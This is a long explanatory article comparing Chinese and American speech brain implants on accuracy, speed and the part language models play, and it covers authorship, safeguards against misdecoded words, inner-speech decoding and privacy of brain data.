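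English systems can also be accurate with software small enough to run on a mobile device. Pandarinath built FETTUCCINE around speech-recognition models, and it reached a word error rate of 4.39% on public recordings of one implant user's brain activity. The models ran on an ordinary mobile device at up to 370 times the speed of the recording.

N-gram models can be large. Feng and colleagues' system needed 320 gigabytes of memory with its 5-gram model and 32 gigabytes with a 4-gram model. Switching to the 4-gram model raised T15's word error rate on the private test sentences only from 1.62% to 1.96%. With no n-gram model, the system needed 5 gigabytes and the error rate was 5.17%.

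Systems that produce text without a separate search have improved quickly. *MAS-BIT* reports a word error rate of 6.93% on T12's recordings, compared with 24.69% for a 2024 system of this kind. But the neural and language parts of these systems are trained to work together, which makes it even harder to measure how much each contributes to the accuracy.

### Electrodes, neural decoders and language models

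The comparisons use different languages and measures, so the table shows what share of the errors each change removed.

| Part changed | Change | Study | Error rate | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Input method to LLM, with more candidates | Yuan and colleagues, Mandarin | 49.31% to 35.92% | 27% |
| Language model | None to 3-gram | NeuroXess and Huashan, Mandarin | 38.5% to 26.9% | 30% |
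| Language model | No separate model to 5-gram | Feng and colleagues, English | 6.81% to 2.57% | 62% |
| Language model | LLM added to 5-gram | *Brain2Speech-Net*, English | 19.7% to 17.2% | 13% |
| Neural decoder | GRU to the team's own network | Feng and colleagues, English | 5.41% to 2.57% | 52% |
| Person and implant | T12 to T15, with the same software | Feng and colleagues, English | 6.19% to 1.62% | 74% |

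The table supports the claim that LLMs improve on earlier methods, but the improvement is smaller than the gain from having a good language model at all. In English, changing the neural decoder removed about four times as large a share of errors as adding an LLM to a 5-gram model, though the two results come from different systems.

The difference between T12 and T15 is the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. T12's benchmark recordings come from two 64-channel arrays, according to *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025), while T15 had 256 electrodes. More electrodes probably helped, but ALS has also affected the two people differently, they read different sentences, and T15's recordings cover 45 sessions while T12's cover 25. The result shows that the quality of the brain data matters a great deal, but it doesn't show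 that the electrodes alone removed 74% of the errors.

He et al. report that T15's word error rate was initially 9.8% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and later averaged 2.5% when he copied sentences. The implant was the same, so the gain must have come from software, more training data, or his practice. Early tests with only 50 possible words had an error rate of 0.44%, which shows how much a small vocabulary can help.

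Mandarin recordings vary just as much between people. Feng and colleagues used the same language models for all four participants in their depth-probe study, but average character accuracy was 66.62% in the best participant and between 46% and 52% in the other three. Among Yuan and colleagues' seven participants, the 95% interval for the LLM's error rate runs from about 14% to 63%. That range is much wider than the 13 points that the full LLM procedure gained over the input method.

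### When the candidates are too poor

Yuan and colleagues reported their main sentence results for only seven of the 12 participants. In the other five, fewer than a tenth of the candidate sequences had under 30% of their syllables wrong, and the team found that sentences were rarely recoverable when the share was that low. Only six of the 12 had more than half of their characters right. Leaving out the weakest recordings is reasonable when comparing language models, but it means the 35.92% error rate does not describe what a typical participant could expect.

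A language model uses the surrounding words to correct errors, so some of those words must be right. If a decoder gets 90% of syllables right and errors are independent, both neighbours of a wrong syllable will be right 81% of the time. At 50% accuracy, this falls to 25%. The model then has little reliable context, and the sentence that reads best may be unrelated to what the person said.

This may be why language models tend to remove a larger share of errors when the brain data are better. On the private benchmark sentences, the 5-gram model removed 69% of the word errors for T15 and 51% for T12. In the comparison of three neural decoders, it removed 62% and 64% of the errors for the two better networks, and 51% for the GRU. The GRU was the weakest of the three, yet it gained less than the Transformer in both percentage points and share of errors removed, although Feng and colleagues emphasise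 that weaker networks gain more percentage points from a language model.

The four Mandarin participants show a similar pattern. The neural decoders' top choices for initials, tones and groups of finals were right 39% of the time on average for the best participant, and 23% to 31% for the others. After the language models chose a sentence, 81% of its initials, tones and finals were right for the best participant, and 64% to 67% for the others. The language models therefore removed about 69% of the errors for the best participant and about half for the rest. These reductions are rough estimates, because the measurements before and after may come from different recordings.

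Most of the remaining mistakes in that study were wrong syllables, not wrong characters for the right syllable. For the best participant, syllable accuracy in the final sentences was 68.93% and character accuracy was 66.62%, so the language models had resolved nearly all the ambiguity between characters that sound alike. A more powerful LLM could still correct some of the wrong syllables from context, but better brain recordings or a better neural decoder would address the cause directly.

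For the StairMed and Huashan trial, nobody outside the team can tell how much of the accuracy comes from the LLM, because Inside BCI gives no accuracy figure without it. The published studies suggest that the neural decoder is fairly good, since no language model has turned mostly wrong syllables into text with over 95% of characters right in an open-ended test. The team could check this by publishing the syllable error rate before the LLM is applied, then decoding the same recordings with an n-gram model instead of the LLM.

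## How close does this come to the speed of conversation?

The woman in the StairMed and Huashan trial communicates at about a third of the speed of ordinary Mandarin conversation when she tries to speak aloud, and at nearly half when she recites words silently. NeuroXess's 300 characters a minute would be faster than people normally talk. People can reach that speed for a few seconds when reading aloud, so the figure may be accurate without being the speed of a conversation.

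### How fast people speak Mandarin

Reports on Chinese speech implants tend to put normal speech at about 150 characters or words a minute. 李 and 王 write that people usually speak at more than 150 characters a minute, and Xu reports that Tao Hu, NeuroXess's founder, gave an average of about 150 words. This is presumably why China Daily described 300 characters a minute as roughly twice the ordinary pace.

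Linguists have measured much higher speeds in conversation. In *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation* (2006), Yuan, Liberman and Cieri divided the number of characters spoken in recorded phone calls by the length of the calls. Mandarin calls averaged 228 characters a minute between strangers and 247 between friends or relatives. These rates include both people's speech and their pauses, so they describe the conversation as a whole.

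Individual speakers have similar rates. *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production by bilingual talkers* measures speed in syllables, which are equivalent to characters here because each Chinese character is one syllable. Native Mandarin speakers averaged about 206 syllables a minute when they answered questions and 226 when they read a passage aloud. Excluding silences, the averages were 279 and 307.

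The answer can depend heavily on how speed is measured. For one set of English calls, Yuan, Liberman and Cieri got 196 words a minute over the whole conversations, 236 when they left out silences, and 164 when they divided by the combined length of all the turns, which often overlapped. An implant's developer could similarly raise its reported speed by leaving out the time between sentences.

The best measure of conversational speed is the 228 to 247 characters a minute from the phone calls, pauses included. StairMed's 110 characters a minute is less than half of that, though it would be nearly three-quarters of a normal speed of 150. The callers spoke about ten characters at a stretch, so the last column of the table shows roughly how long one turn would take.

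| | Characters a minute | Seconds per character | Seconds for ten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroXess, unpublished claim | 300 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Phone calls between friends or relatives | 247 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Phone calls between strangers | 228 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| StairMed and Huashan, silent | 110 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| StairMed and Huashan, aloud | 80 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| NeuroXess and Huashan, published | 50 | 1.2 | 12 |

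These are averages, and many people speak more slowly. Speeds in the English calls ranged from 111 to 291 words a minute, and older people tended to be slower. An implant might therefore restore a patient's own normal pace well before it reached 228 words a minute.

### Characters, words and letters

Developers of English-language implants report speed in words a minute, which can't be compared directly with characters a minute. Many Chinese words have two characters, and English words vary in their number of syllables.

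Syllables also carry different amounts of information in different languages. Scientific American describes a comparison of seven languages in which Mandarin speakers said the fewest syllables per second. But each Mandarin syllable carried more information, possibly because of its tone, so Mandarin and Spanish speakers conveyed information at about the same rate.

The phone calls provide a way to convert between Mandarin and English speeds. English speakers averaged 193 words a minute with strangers and 214 with friends or relatives. Dividing the Mandarin rates by the English ones gives 1.18 characters per word for strangers and 1.15 for friends or relatives. An English implant that produces 62 words a minute is therefore about as far from normal conversation as a Mandarin implant that produces 72 or 73 characters a minute. Because this ratio compares speaking speeds, a translation of 100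 English words might need more or fewer than 118 characters.

"Characters" can also mean letters, so speeds given in characters a minute are not always comparable. Mass General Brigham describes an implant that lets paralysed people type in English by attempting finger movements, at up to 110 characters a minute. That is 22 words a minute, equivalent to about 25 Chinese characters. StairMed's silent-speech result is also 110 characters a minute, but in Chinese characters, so by this measure its system is more than four times as fast.

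Tao Hu's December 2025 aim of 300 words a minute may reflect a similar confusion. English news reports often translate 字, which means "character", as "word", so he may have meant 300 characters a minute, the speed the company said it had reached five months later. If he did mean words, his aim would be equivalent to about 350 characters a minute.

### How the American implants compare

In 2023, Pat Bennett, who has ALS, reached 62 words a minute with an implant at Stanford, more than three times the previous record for a BCI, according to Stanford Medicine (2023). But the word error rate was 23.8% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to 虎嗅's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026). The same article reports that a severely paralysed woman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reached 78 words a minute, also in 2023.

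Three years later, speeds are similar. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced in October 2026 that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) gives a word error rate of 5.8%, again with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. This is much more accurate than the Stanford result, but Neuralink hasn't published a paper or described the task. 虎嗅 asks whether 75 was a peak or an average, and whether the participant was given the sentences in advance.

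The University of California, Davis has better evidence from everyday life. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* names Casey Harrell as the man who used the university's implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harrell produced nearly 2 million words at an average of 56 a minute. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so a typical one took him about 12 seconds, compared with three to four for an ordinary speaker.

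| Implant | Reported speed | Share of normal speed | Type of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairMed and Huashan, silent | 110 characters | 48% | Free expression after more than a month of training |
| UCSF, 2023 | 78 words | 40% | Research sessions |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 words | 39% | Task not disclosed, first week |
| StairMed and Huashan, aloud | 80 characters | 35% | Free expression after more than a month of training |
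| Stanford, 2023 | 62 words | 32% | Research sessions |
| UC Davis, 2026 | 56 words | 29% | Average at home |

The table gives each system's speed as a share of the speed of phone calls between strangers in the same language. On speed alone, the StairMed system matches the American ones when its user tries to speak aloud and beats them when she is silent. Overall quality is harder to compare, because the Chinese team counts wrong characters and the American teams count wrong words. Many Chinese words have two characters, so if 5% of characters are wrong, nearly 10% of words could be wrong. It is also harder to average a good result over months at home than to achieve one in a test.

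In September 2026, the Texas company Paradromics announced that a Michigan woman in her 60s with motor neuron disease had used its implant to choose her own words, answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on a live phone call. Paradromics (2026) quotes two of her answers that came out exactly as she intended, but the result can't be placed in the table because the announcement gives neither a speed nor an overall error rate. The call is still a relevant test, because her grandchildren had to follow the conversation without seeing her face or a screen of text.

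All the American speeds fall between 29% and 40% of normal, even though the implants and software differ. The main limit may be how fast someone with severe paralysis can attempt to speak. Computing power is unlikely to be the only obstacle, since Pandarinath's decoder can process recordings hundreds of times faster than the person produced them. Similarly, StairMed's system could produce 110 characters a minute when its user made no sound, so its software probably did not limit her to 80 when she tried to make sound.

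### Is it faster than eye tracking?

Many people who can't speak or use their hands communicate with an eye tracker. A camera follows their gaze as they look at letters or words on a screen, and the computer types what they select.

According to Inside BCI, the StairMed and Huashan team estimates that eye tracking and scalp electrodes usually produce fewer than 40 characters a minute. 李 and 王 put the fastest existing aid at about 50. The StairMed implant is 1.6 times as fast as that aid when its user tries to speak aloud and 2.2 times as fast when she is silent.

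Both estimates appear in coverage of the team's own announcement, and neither measures how fast this woman can type with her eyes. The team could time how long she takes to produce the same sentences correctly with an eye tracker and with the implant. Time spent on corrections would matter because someone using an eye tracker chooses every letter or word and can see mistakes as they happen.

The implant also lets the user look at the person she is talking to, whereas an eye tracker requires her to look at the keyboard.

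NeuroXess's published system does less well. It produces 49.7 characters a minute, which only matches the fastest existing aid, even though its participant could speak normally.

### Why a 65-millisecond delay does not mean fast speech

NeuroXess's published system reached about 50 characters a minute. It would reach more than 900 if it could produce a new syllable every 65 milliseconds, the latency that Pandaily gives.

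Latency is how long the computer takes to respond to a syllable, but speed also depends on how soon the next syllable arrives. Because the participant paused between words, each character took about 1.2 seconds in total. Removing the 65-millisecond latency entirely would have raised the speed to about 52 characters a minute at most.

The start-up from Westlake University has an even wider gap between decoding delay and the time each character takes. 童 reports a decoding delay of less than 10 milliseconds and a speed of 30 characters a minute, or one every two seconds, so the computer is idle for nearly all of that time.

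A system can also be fast despite a long delay. Live television subtitles may appear several seconds late and still keep up with the speaker, because the subtitler works on one sentence while the speaker says the next. A speech implant can likewise keep up with its user if its software processes earlier syllables while the user attempts new ones.

Conversation requires both a high speaking rate and a short delay before the other person starts to hear the reply. Even with no delay, someone producing 80 characters a minute needs 7.5 seconds for a ten-character reply.

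### Could NeuroXess have reached 300 characters a minute?

A person could speak 300 characters a minute for a short time. Mandarin speakers read aloud at about 307 syllables a minute, excluding silences, so a fluent reader gets through a ten-character sentence in about two seconds. NeuroXess's participant may well have been able to do the same. Keeping up 300 characters a minute with pauses included would be harder, since that is 21% to 32% faster than the phone conversations.

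Decoding speech at 300 characters a minute would be a much bigger change. The system in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* uses a one-second window for each syllable, and at that pace the window would contain five syllables. Its language model added 0.15 seconds per character, which would take up three-quarters of the 0.2 seconds available for each one.

NeuroXess would therefore have needed either a substantially different decoder, perhaps one that handles continuous speech as the American systems do, or an easier test, such as choosing between a few known sentences.

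To judge the claim, a reader would need to know:

- The character error rate across all attempts, including failed ones. Even if only 5% of characters were wrong, the user would see a mistake every four seconds.
- Whether the text was open or fixed, and whether the system had trained on it.
- How long the person kept up the speed, and whether the clock kept running between sentences. Ten characters in two seconds and 3,000 characters in ten minutes both work out at 300 a minute, but only the second would be good evidence of conversational speed.
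- Whether the person was speaking aloud. If so, a recording of their voice would show how fast they were really talking and whether the text kept up.

The figure of 300 characters a minute is most likely a peak speed over short sentences, by someone who can speak. That would still be an important technical result, because it would show that an implant can decode Mandarin at a natural pace. It would not show that someone with ALS could communicate at that speed, since the disease may prevent them from attempting words so quickly.

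### Reading the text aloud in a cloned voice

In the StairMed system, a synthesiser reads the decoded text aloud in the patient's cloned voice. It can read at any speed, so the voice sounds fluent even if the words took a long time to decode. But it can't read words that the system hasn't decoded yet, so the listener still has to wait for them.

If the user tries to say a ten-character sentence at 80 characters a minute, and the voice plays only once the sentence is complete, the other person hears nothing for 7.5 seconds, then a sentence that lasts about 2.5 seconds. The whole turn takes ten seconds, about four times as long as usual. In person, though not on the phone, the listener could shorten the wait by reading the text on a screen as it appears.

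The system could instead speak each character as soon as it is ready. The reply would begin within about a second but would be halting, and the language model could not use later words to correct earlier ones. The team has not disclosed how long its system waits before speaking.

A long silence also makes it hard to take turns. Someone on the other end of a phone may assume that the user has nothing to say, or that the connection has failed, and start talking again. Interrupting is even harder. A user at 80 characters a minute needs 1.5 seconds to attempt the two syllables of 等等 ("wait"), and the other person says about six syllables in that time. A button or a simple movement that plays a stored "wait" might work better.

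One advantage of the cloned voice in Mandarin is that the synthesiser can look up the tones if the characters are right, so the listener hears "buy" and not "sell" even if the tone was unclear in the brain signal. However, it has to guess the intonation of the sentence. 你去 can be a statement ("you're going") or, with a different pitch at the end, a question. The text alone doesn't show which the user meant, or whether a reply of 好 ("fine") was cheerful or irritated.

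### Turning brain signals directly into sound

Other teams skip the text and generate sound while the user is still trying to speak. The decoder estimates vocal features such as pitch and loudness from each short stretch of brain activity, and a synthesiser immediately turns them into audio. Nature's *Brain implant translates thoughts to speech in an instant* (2025) describes a system built by UCSF researchers that streams a voice in this way.

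A team at UC Davis has reduced the delay to 10 milliseconds, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). The voice of a 46-year-old man with ALS reached 94% word intelligibility in a reanalysis of the data, and a 58-year-old trained singer with the disease sang a musical scale. Outside experts told the newspaper that the system still needs real-time tests.

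With such a short delay, the other person hears the user start to speak almost at once and knows to wait. The user can interrupt someone, murmur agreement while they talk, or stop halfway through a word. She can also control her intonation instead of relying on a synthesiser to infer it.

Direct synthesis doesn't make slow speech faster. If someone needs 7.5 seconds to attempt ten characters, the listener hears them spread over 7.5 seconds. With a cloned voice that reads finished text, the listener hears a late but fluent reply, while with direct synthesis the reply starts immediately but is slow. Many people might prefer the cloned voice for a long explanation, but direct synthesis is probably better for a quick exchange, where a single "yes" at the right moment can be enough.

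Direct voice output also offers fewer chances to correct mistakes, because a language model can't change a sound the listener has already heard. The listener has to work out unclear words from context. A system could play the direct voice immediately and show corrected text on a screen a few seconds later.

None of the four Chinese trials has reported a voice produced directly from brain signals. This would be harder in Mandarin than in English, because the decoder would have to use pitch to reproduce the tone of each syllable and the intonation of the whole sentence at once. StairMed and Huashan could use the recordings from their tone implant to test whether brain signals are precise enough for this.

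## Whose words are they when the model fills the gaps?

A weak speech implant makes obvious mistakes. If the screen shows "I river sleep", the listener knows to ask again. A strong language model can turn the same poor signal into "I want to sleep", and then only the user knows whether she meant it. Better language models leave fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to notice, especially when a familiar cloned voice reads them out.

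Error rates don't show how much this matters. Suppose a woman with ALS tries to say 我不要插管, "I don't want to be intubated", and the system misses 不, "not". The result is a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, but it counts as one missing character out of five, the same as a dropped grammatical particle. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report errors of sound and errors of meaning separately. Listeners can often work out a slightly wrong word, but they have no reason to doubt a plausible sentence.

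### Names, dialect and swearing

The system is most likely to misrepresent the user when she says something that the language model rates as improbable. Suppose she tries to say her nephew's unusual name, and the neural decoder gives the name a probability of 0.90 and a similar-sounding common word 0.10 (all numbers in this example are invented). If a weak language model rates the common word five times as likely as the name, the name still has the higher combined score, 0.90 to 0.50. A stronger model might rate the common word 1,000 times as likely because that word fits the sentence much better. The common word then has the higher score, 100 to 0.90, although the brain signal clearly favoured the name.

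A stronger model can also help with names. If someone mentioned the nephew a minute earlier, an LLM can raise the probability of his name.

Because of their dialect, many people from southern China pronounce *shi* and *si* alike, so their attempts at the two syllables may produce very similar brain signals. The language model then has to choose between "ten" and "four", and a question about four tablets could come out as a question about ten. Developers also usually train chatbots to avoid offensive language. If a chatbot writes the final sentence, it may leave out swearing and make a patient who is furious with a carer seem mildly annoyed. None of the four Chinese trials has reported separate error rates for names, dialect or swearing.

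### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to show the user the text before anyone hears it. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes an English system that displays a man's decoded words on a screen, then reads them in a voice designed to sound like his own before he had ALS. The user needs time to read each sentence and a way to reject a wrong one before the system speaks it.

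StairMed's reported results give a rough idea of how much time it takes to check and repeat sentences. The table assumes that every sentence has ten characters, errors are independent, checking a sentence takes two seconds, and the user repeats the whole sentence if any character is wrong.

| | Trying to speak aloud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported characters a minute | 80 | 110 |
| Characters a minute with a two-second check | 63 | 80 |
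| Sentences right first time | 60% | 35% |
| Correct characters a minute after checks and repeats | 38 | 28 |

Silent speech is faster at first but slower once the user has corrected everything. Both corrected speeds are below the 50 characters a minute that 李 and 王 give for the fastest existing aid. These are pessimistic estimates, because people let small mistakes pass and real errors tend to cluster.

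Repeating everything is also a slow way to fix one word. In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) suggest letting the user choose from other likely sentences or spell out the wrong word. She could also repeat just that word, and the software could combine the evidence from both attempts. Choosing from a list works only if the right sentence is on it. Yuan and colleagues already narrow their candidates to three, but pass them to the LLM without showing the patient.

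A confidence display takes less time, because the user stops only at words marked as doubtful. But it has to show the right probability. In the example of the nephew's name, the combined score gives the wrong word about 99%, so a display based on that score would mark the mistake as almost certainly correct. The neural decoder gave the same word only 10%. Khajehnejad and colleagues want interfaces to distinguish words that the brain signal supports from words that the model inferred. That distinction would flag this error. They also recommend that the system output nothing when the evidence is too weak, and they write that studies often omit measurements of whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy.

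Engineers can also lower λ, the language model's weight. In the same example, the decoder outputs the name only if λ is below about 0.32. Lowering λ causes no delay by itself, but the user would have to spend time fixing many errors that the language model now corrects. Sankaran and colleagues argue that users should be able to choose the balance between speed and accuracy and change it to suit the situation. Someone might want fast output with friends and slower, more accurate output with a lawyer.

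Adapting the language model to the person's writing could solve the name problem without delaying conversation. If this made the name 200 times as likely, the common word's advantage would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of five, and the system would choose the name.

However, old messages may reflect a life the patient no longer leads. 江 reports that Li, the woman in the StairMed trial, often ran marathons before her illness. Her messages from that time might help the model with her relatives' names but probably contain little about ventilators or carers. Sharing them would also give the developer a lot of private information. Khajehnejad and colleagues say users should be able to inspect, correct and delete whatever the system remembers about them.

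No Chinese team has published measurements of how these safeguards affect speed or how many wrong sentences they catch.

### Is the sentence still hers?

He and colleagues write that language models raise the question of "who said what" when a person and a machine share control of the output. The concern is that a model may change an unusual message into something closer to what people typically say. Sankaran and colleagues take this seriously but argue that limiting language models would often give users less control, because without a model the output contains so many errors that it is even further from what the user meant.

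Their argument is strongest for what they call "autocorrect", where the model helps identify words the user has already tried to say. It is weaker for "autocomplete", where the model predicts words she has not yet attempted. Autocomplete could make conversation much faster, but she may accept a suggestion that is only close to what she meant because continuing would be tiring. Khajehnejad and colleagues consider an AI system a co-author when it paraphrases or predicts what comes next. They want developers to describe such output as "co-expression" and let users turn the feature off.

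The line between autocorrect and autocomplete is not always clear. StairMed's LLM corrects the decoder's output, which is autocorrect. But if the decoder can't read the sounds for half a sentence, a model that fills them in from context is doing much the same as autocomplete, even though the user tried to say the words.

Defenders of prediction can point out that people already accept it elsewhere. Phone keyboards suggest words and change spellings, and human interpreters choose their own wording, but most people still regard the message as the writer's or speaker's. The alternative for someone with ALS may also involve more guessing, without the brain signals that help guide an LLM's predictions. 江 writes that patients' conversations gradually come to depend on other people repeatedly guessing what they mean.

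A phone user can delete a wrong word, and someone using an interpreter can often interrupt or shake their head. But a person with severe paralysis may be able to correct the speech implant's mistakes only by speaking through it. If she tries to say "I didn't mean that", the same decoder and language model have to decode that sentence correctly.

This is a good argument for giving every user a separate way to object, but it does not justify removing the language model. Sankaran and colleagues suggest that users could object with an attempted hand movement, which some implants can reliably distinguish from attempted speech, or with any physical ability they still have, such as moving the eyes or a foot. For people who have no reliable second signal, a fluent system could be more dangerous than one with obvious errors.

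### Medical and legal decisions

Sankaran and colleagues give legal testimony as a case where confidence in the words matters more than speed. They suggest that the user endorse important messages with a separate, highly reliable signal.

The same approach would suit medical consent. Before a doctor acts on "I want to be intubated", the patient could use her eyes to answer a yes-or-no question and then its reverse, "Would you prefer not to have the tube?" If each answer had a 5% chance of being misread, and the errors were independent, both would be misread only 0.25% of the time. This would take perhaps a minute, a short delay for such a decision.

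A written record could help if a relative or court later questioned the message. It would need to include the final text, the neural decoder's probabilities and the rejected candidates. These would show how strongly the brain signal supported each word, though they could not prove what she intended. They might also reveal words she considered and decided not to say, so access would need to be limited.

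Consent to the trial raises the same issue. A participant with ALS can agree to surgery while other people still understand some of her speech, but she may want to leave the trial after she has lost that speech. The team could agree with her on a signal for withdrawal before the operation, so that she can leave without relying on the company's software.

### Can the implant decode private thoughts?

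Inner speech, or talking silently to oneself, activates some of the same brain areas as trying to speak. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied it in four people with implants, three with ALS and one who had had a stroke. They tried to say seven short English words and, separately, imagined saying them. The brain activity for imagined words looked like a weaker version of the activity for attempted ones. In one participant, a simple classifier identified 97.9% of attempted words and up to 72.6% of imagined ones, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

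The team also decoded whole imagined sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was between 14% and 33% in three participants. With 125,000 words, it ranged from 26% to 54% in the two tested. The participants imagined these sentences on request, which is different from having private thoughts decoded against their will.

Kunz and colleagues tested something closer to private thought by asking two participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial, as they would if the participants were counting silently. The software could output only numbers in this analysis, so the results were far from a transcript of the participants' thoughts.

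When participants thought freely, for instance about a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. A few phrases were plausible, but the team did not publish them because it could not tell whether they matched what the person was thinking. A stronger language model could make such output much more fluent without any more information from the brain. A plausible transcript would therefore be weak evidence that an implant had read someone's private thoughts.

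A more immediate risk is that an implant might output words the user was only thinking. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder only on attempted speech, but it could also decode inner speech better than chance. They tested two ways to prevent accidental output.

One approach was to train the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. Trying to speak shifts the average activity in these areas in a way that imagining speech does not, and this difference appeared even in a man who could move only his eyes. The method blocked inner speech without making the decoding of attempted speech less accurate, but the team tested it only on recordings, not in live use.

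The other was a lock for people who want to communicate through inner speech. The system ignores everything until the user imagines saying a keyword. In a live test with one participant, it was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had used the keyword. That percentage and its confidence interval correspond to one mistake in 80 attempts. The result is promising, but 80 attempts are too few to show how often the lock would open by accident over a whole day of ordinary thinking.

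The choice of lock matters for StairMed because its system is fastest when Li recites words silently. If she does this in her head, training the decoder to ignore inner speech would disable her fastest way to communicate. She would need a keyword or another deliberate signal instead.

### When listening sets off the decoder

Hearing other people talk can also activate speech areas, which is a problem for a device meant for conversation. *Don't put words in my mouth* (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the brain. The team trained a decoder on seven syllables that the participants said aloud, then ran it while the participants watched and listened to a woman saying the same syllables. The decoder mistook heard syllables for spoken ones 36.57% of the time on average, ranging from 4.29% to 92.86%.

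Listening caused only some of these errors. During pauses in the listening task, when participants heard nothing, the decoder still detected speech 23.34% of the time. After the team corrected for differences in background activity between recordings, the averages fell to 21.14% for heard syllables and 7.50% for pauses. Listening added about 13 or 14 percentage points both before and after the correction, and unstable background signals probably account for much of the rest.

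These errors can probably be prevented. Schippers and colleagues trained another classifier to distinguish speaking, listening and rest, and it was right about 91% of the time, compared with about 68% by chance. They suggest using a classifier like this to block heard speech before it reaches the decoder.

In *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of safeguard in two people who could not speak after strokes. One model detected possible speech, a second checked that the person was really trying to speak, and a third identified the word from a list of ten. The team also trained the system on brain activity recorded during reading and listening, although one participant's detector used only the listening data.

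The system did not activate during a total of 63.2 minutes in which participants read or listened to a podcast, though it did respond to a laugh from one of them. It detected 95.6% of one participant's real attempts to speak and 98.0% of the other's. When the team reanalysed the recordings without the safeguards, false activations occurred as often as every 27.2 seconds in one participant and every three minutes in the other. At the higher rate, a language model could turn stray brain activity into words more than 130 times an hour.

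The check added only about a tenth of a second in this study, because the word classifier already waited at least three seconds. In a faster system, it could add one to two seconds. When Silva and colleagues asked both participants whether that delay would be worthwhile, one preferred the more reliable system in every situation. The other wanted it for formal occasions, such as a presentation at work, but for informal conversation strongly preferred a faster system with some false activations. This supports letting users choose, though two people are too few to show what most users would want.

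Another safeguard, a list of alternative sentences, gives the user more to read, so developers need to make sure that the system does not decode reading the list as speech.

Mandarin speakers face the same issue. Yuan and colleagues decoded sentences that their participants heard, with 21.80% of characters wrong in the best case, compared with 14.71% for spoken sentences. Stored brain recordings could therefore reveal some of what relatives or doctors said to a patient, and those people may never have agreed to that. The result does not show that an ordinary speech implant would transcribe other people by accident, because the team trained this decoder on heard speech.

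### Who holds the brain data?

Li communicates with her family through a phone app, according to 江. The system's LLM is too big for most phones, so it probably runs on a server. If an outside company owns the server, that company could receive everything she says to her husband or her doctor, including candidate sentences the system rejected. It might not receive brain recordings, because the LLM can work from decoded syllables.

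The text does not have to leave the hospital. Yuan and colleagues designed their 7-billion-parameter model to run locally, and some English decoders are small enough to run on a phone. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend decoding on the user's own device where possible, which would also keep the system working if the internet connection failed.

The brain recordings may be more sensitive than the text because researchers can analyse them again with better software. If the signals contain inner speech, a recording made for one purpose could later reveal words the person never tried to say. Kunz and colleagues made their neural data public, while Schippers and colleagues did not publish theirs because some participants had not agreed to public sharing.

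Hospitals and companies in China may both want to use the recordings. INSIDE, for example, trained its model on Huashan's database. Before joining a trial, a patient would need to know who keeps her data, whether a company can use it to develop other products, and whether she can have it deleted if she leaves.

China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for BCI research in February 2024. They call for ethics review, informed consent and protection of participants' privacy, and warn against using BCIs in ways that weaken people's own decision-making. A language model that replaces a patient's words with more probable ones could conflict with that principle. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, generally requires separate consent for the use of sensitive data, including medical and biometric data. Consent to surgery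 would therefore probably not allow an outside LLM company to process the patient's conversations.

UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology is a newer international standard, but it is not legally binding. Khajehnejad and colleagues say it emphasises freedom of thought, privacy and accountability throughout a device's life. They propose separate permissions for decoding attempted speech, decoding inner speech, remembering conversations and sending data to remote servers. Users should be able to change these permissions later, and someone who depends on the implant to speak would need a way to change them that doesn't rely on its decoder.

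## When could patients get a speech implant?

No regulator appears to have approved a speech implant, so patients can get one only by joining a trial. StairMed and Huashan plan to enroll four people in their trial. If it goes well, Chinese regulators might approve a speech implant in 2029 or 2030, which would be too late for many people who have ALS today.

### The implant on sale closes a glove

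Chinese patients can already buy one brain implant, Neuracle's NEO, which helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp objects. Regulators approved it on 13 March 2026, and surgeons at Huashan carried out the first commercial operation on 13 July. Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026) reports 14 commercial implants by 5 December.

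NEO is for people whose neck injury has paralysed all four limbs and left them unable to grasp. Users must be aged 18 to 60, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026). They must also still have some function in the upper arm, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*.

Neuracle tested NEO in 32 people. Three months after surgery, all of them grasped better with the glove, and 22 (68.8%) also improved by at least six points on a standard arm test without the glove, according to 虎嗅网's *全球首例获批植入式脑机接口NEO完成商业化手术，面向脊髓损伤患者* (2026). Yicai Global reports that after 12 months, 81.3% had significantly better arm function without any external device. Some of that improvement may come from the training, since users practise six hours a day for more than a month. Neither report mentions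 a comparison group that did the same training without an implant.

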